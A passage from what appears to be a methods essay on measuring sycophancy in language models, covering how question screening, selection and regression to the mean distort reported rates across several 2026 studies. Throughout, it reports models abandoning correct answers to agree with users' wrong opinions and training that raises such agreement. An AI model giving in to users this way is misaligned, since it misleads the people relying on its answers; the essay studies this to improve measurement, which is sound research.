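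Larger models had lower sycophancy and regression rates, but not consistently higher self-correction rates. Seo and colleagues conclude that larger models resist wrong opinions better but don't recover better from their own errors. However, each model's self-correction rate is measured on the questions it got wrong, which differ between models. A large model answers most easy questions correctly, so its errors tend to be on harder questions than a small model's. Comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong would be fairer.

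*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate groups of questions, but with different messages for each. It measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a note |
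|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Without a neutral second turn, neither column shows how many answers would have changed anyway. A comparison within the second group avoids this problem. On the same questions, the share of wrong answers corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points in every model when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

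Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training lowered Llama 3.1's rate of giving in by 32.9 points, but it also lowered its rate of correction by about 50 points. Accuracy before any feedback fell by 7 points, so the rates before and after training cover somewhat different questions. A net change of 7 points could hardly explain the 50-point fall, but it could matter for the study's smaller effects.

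### The questions left after screening

Strict screening gives more confidence that the model knew the answer but may leave few questions. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with 1,500 factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. This left between 22 and 313 questions (1.5% to 20.9%), depending on the model. The user then pressed a particular false answer over four turns. The model with 22 questions adopted the false answer on 20 of them (91%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 99%).

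Since only that false answer counts, chance changes to other answers don't inflate the rate. But each model has its own set of questions. The smallest version of Qwen 3.5 adopted the false answer on 89.7% of its questions and the largest on 55.4%, a difference of 34.3 points. On the 78 questions that all three sizes had answered correctly twice, the difference was 44.9 points. The difference was probably smaller on the separate sets because the largest model's set included harder questions, whose answers it may have known less firmly.

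Dutta and colleagues also took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in and asked the question again, once with the whole conversation in view and once with a history containing only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The model answered correctly in 16 cases with the whole conversation and in 42 with the neutral history. Some recovery was likely anyway, because Dutta and colleagues selected cases in which the model had just failed. This selection can't explain the difference between the two versions, because both start from the same 46 failures. The corresponding comparisons for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

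Excluding a few questions can change a result considerably. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about the answer format from the user's pushback into the original question. This made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often, by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, but by 19.0 points on the 36 that a second model had also answered correctly. On the six excluded questions, it must have given in less often, by about 14 points. Gupta and colleagues rely on the 36 shared questions because their main claim is about a difference between the two models.

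They also drew 20 answers per question and condition. If a model gives in 20% of the time, its most probable reply is still to hold its position, so a single answer from greedy decoding would show no sycophancy.

Researchers who study how sycophancy works inside a model sometimes select only questions on which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own and wrongly after the user stated a wrong opinion. The rate of sycophancy in this set is 100% by construction, so it doesn't measure how common sycophancy is. Chen and colleagues then disabled a few attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and sycophancy fell substantially.

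Some of that fall could be regression to the mean, because a disturbance can only lower a rate of 100%, and borderline cases are the easiest to reverse. But accuracy when the user gave no opinion also started at 100% in the selected questions, and it fell only slightly. This suggests that the heads carry the user's opinion. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the fall comes from disturbance alone.

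### Selecting sensitive items and checking them

An auditor can also select for sensitivity deliberately, provided that new data test the selection. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of training runs through 741 saved versions. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves and ran every item with both possible verdicts. A model that ignored its earlier turn would then flip exactly half the time on average, whatever its own view:

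(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%

This design removes selection by the first answer. It also shows when a model begins to take its earlier turn into account. At the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, close to the memoryless rate. By step 4,000 of the next stage, it did so 22% of the time.

For an audit of Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai looked for the 48 of 240 items on which an opposing opinion raised the flip rate most compared with a neutral remark. They defined this list using replies they had set aside, then checked how well other measurements could predict it.

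| Source of the predicted list | Items found, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| The model's own preceding training stage | About 43 |
| A differently trained model from the same base | About 24 |
| Random choice | About 10 |
| Items that flip most without pressure | None |

The list is noisy because it rests on a limited number of replies per condition, so even a perfect prediction of the true effects would probably miss a few items. The last row is worse than random largely because of a ceiling. If an answer already flips 80% of the time without pressure, pressure can add at most 20 percentage points. An auditor who looked for sensitivity to pressure by repeating questions and keeping those with the least steady answers would choose the wrong items.

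The first row suggests a form of sample splitting in which an auditor selects items using the preceding training stage and uses every answer from the released model for measurement. Few outside auditors have access to that stage of commercial models, and the figures come from one released model.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model becomes more sycophantic when an AI judge rewards it for expressing a value such as empathy. From 3,602 values, the researchers deliberately chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. For each one, they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a judge that emphasised the value and once with a judge that emphasised its opposite.

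After training, the models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of tests on average when the judge had emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when it had emphasised the opposite. The first rate was higher for all 20 values, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. For 20 values chosen at random, it was higher for some and lower for others.

A winner's curse alone doesn't explain the consistent result, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values by how judges scored answers, then measured the behaviour of newly trained models on separate test prompts. The results for the random values also show that the procedure doesn't produce a positive gap for every value. But the average of 2.95 points comes from values selected for a link to sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of how much accidental sycophancy such training causes in deployed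 systems.

The ranking within the 20 is much less certain. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. With 3,328 test prompts per model, the standard error of one gap is up to about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. If all 20 values had the same true effect of 2.95 points, the largest observed gap would still be about 5.2 on average with noise of that size. Training new models for supportiveness would show whether it has a stronger effect than the other selected values.
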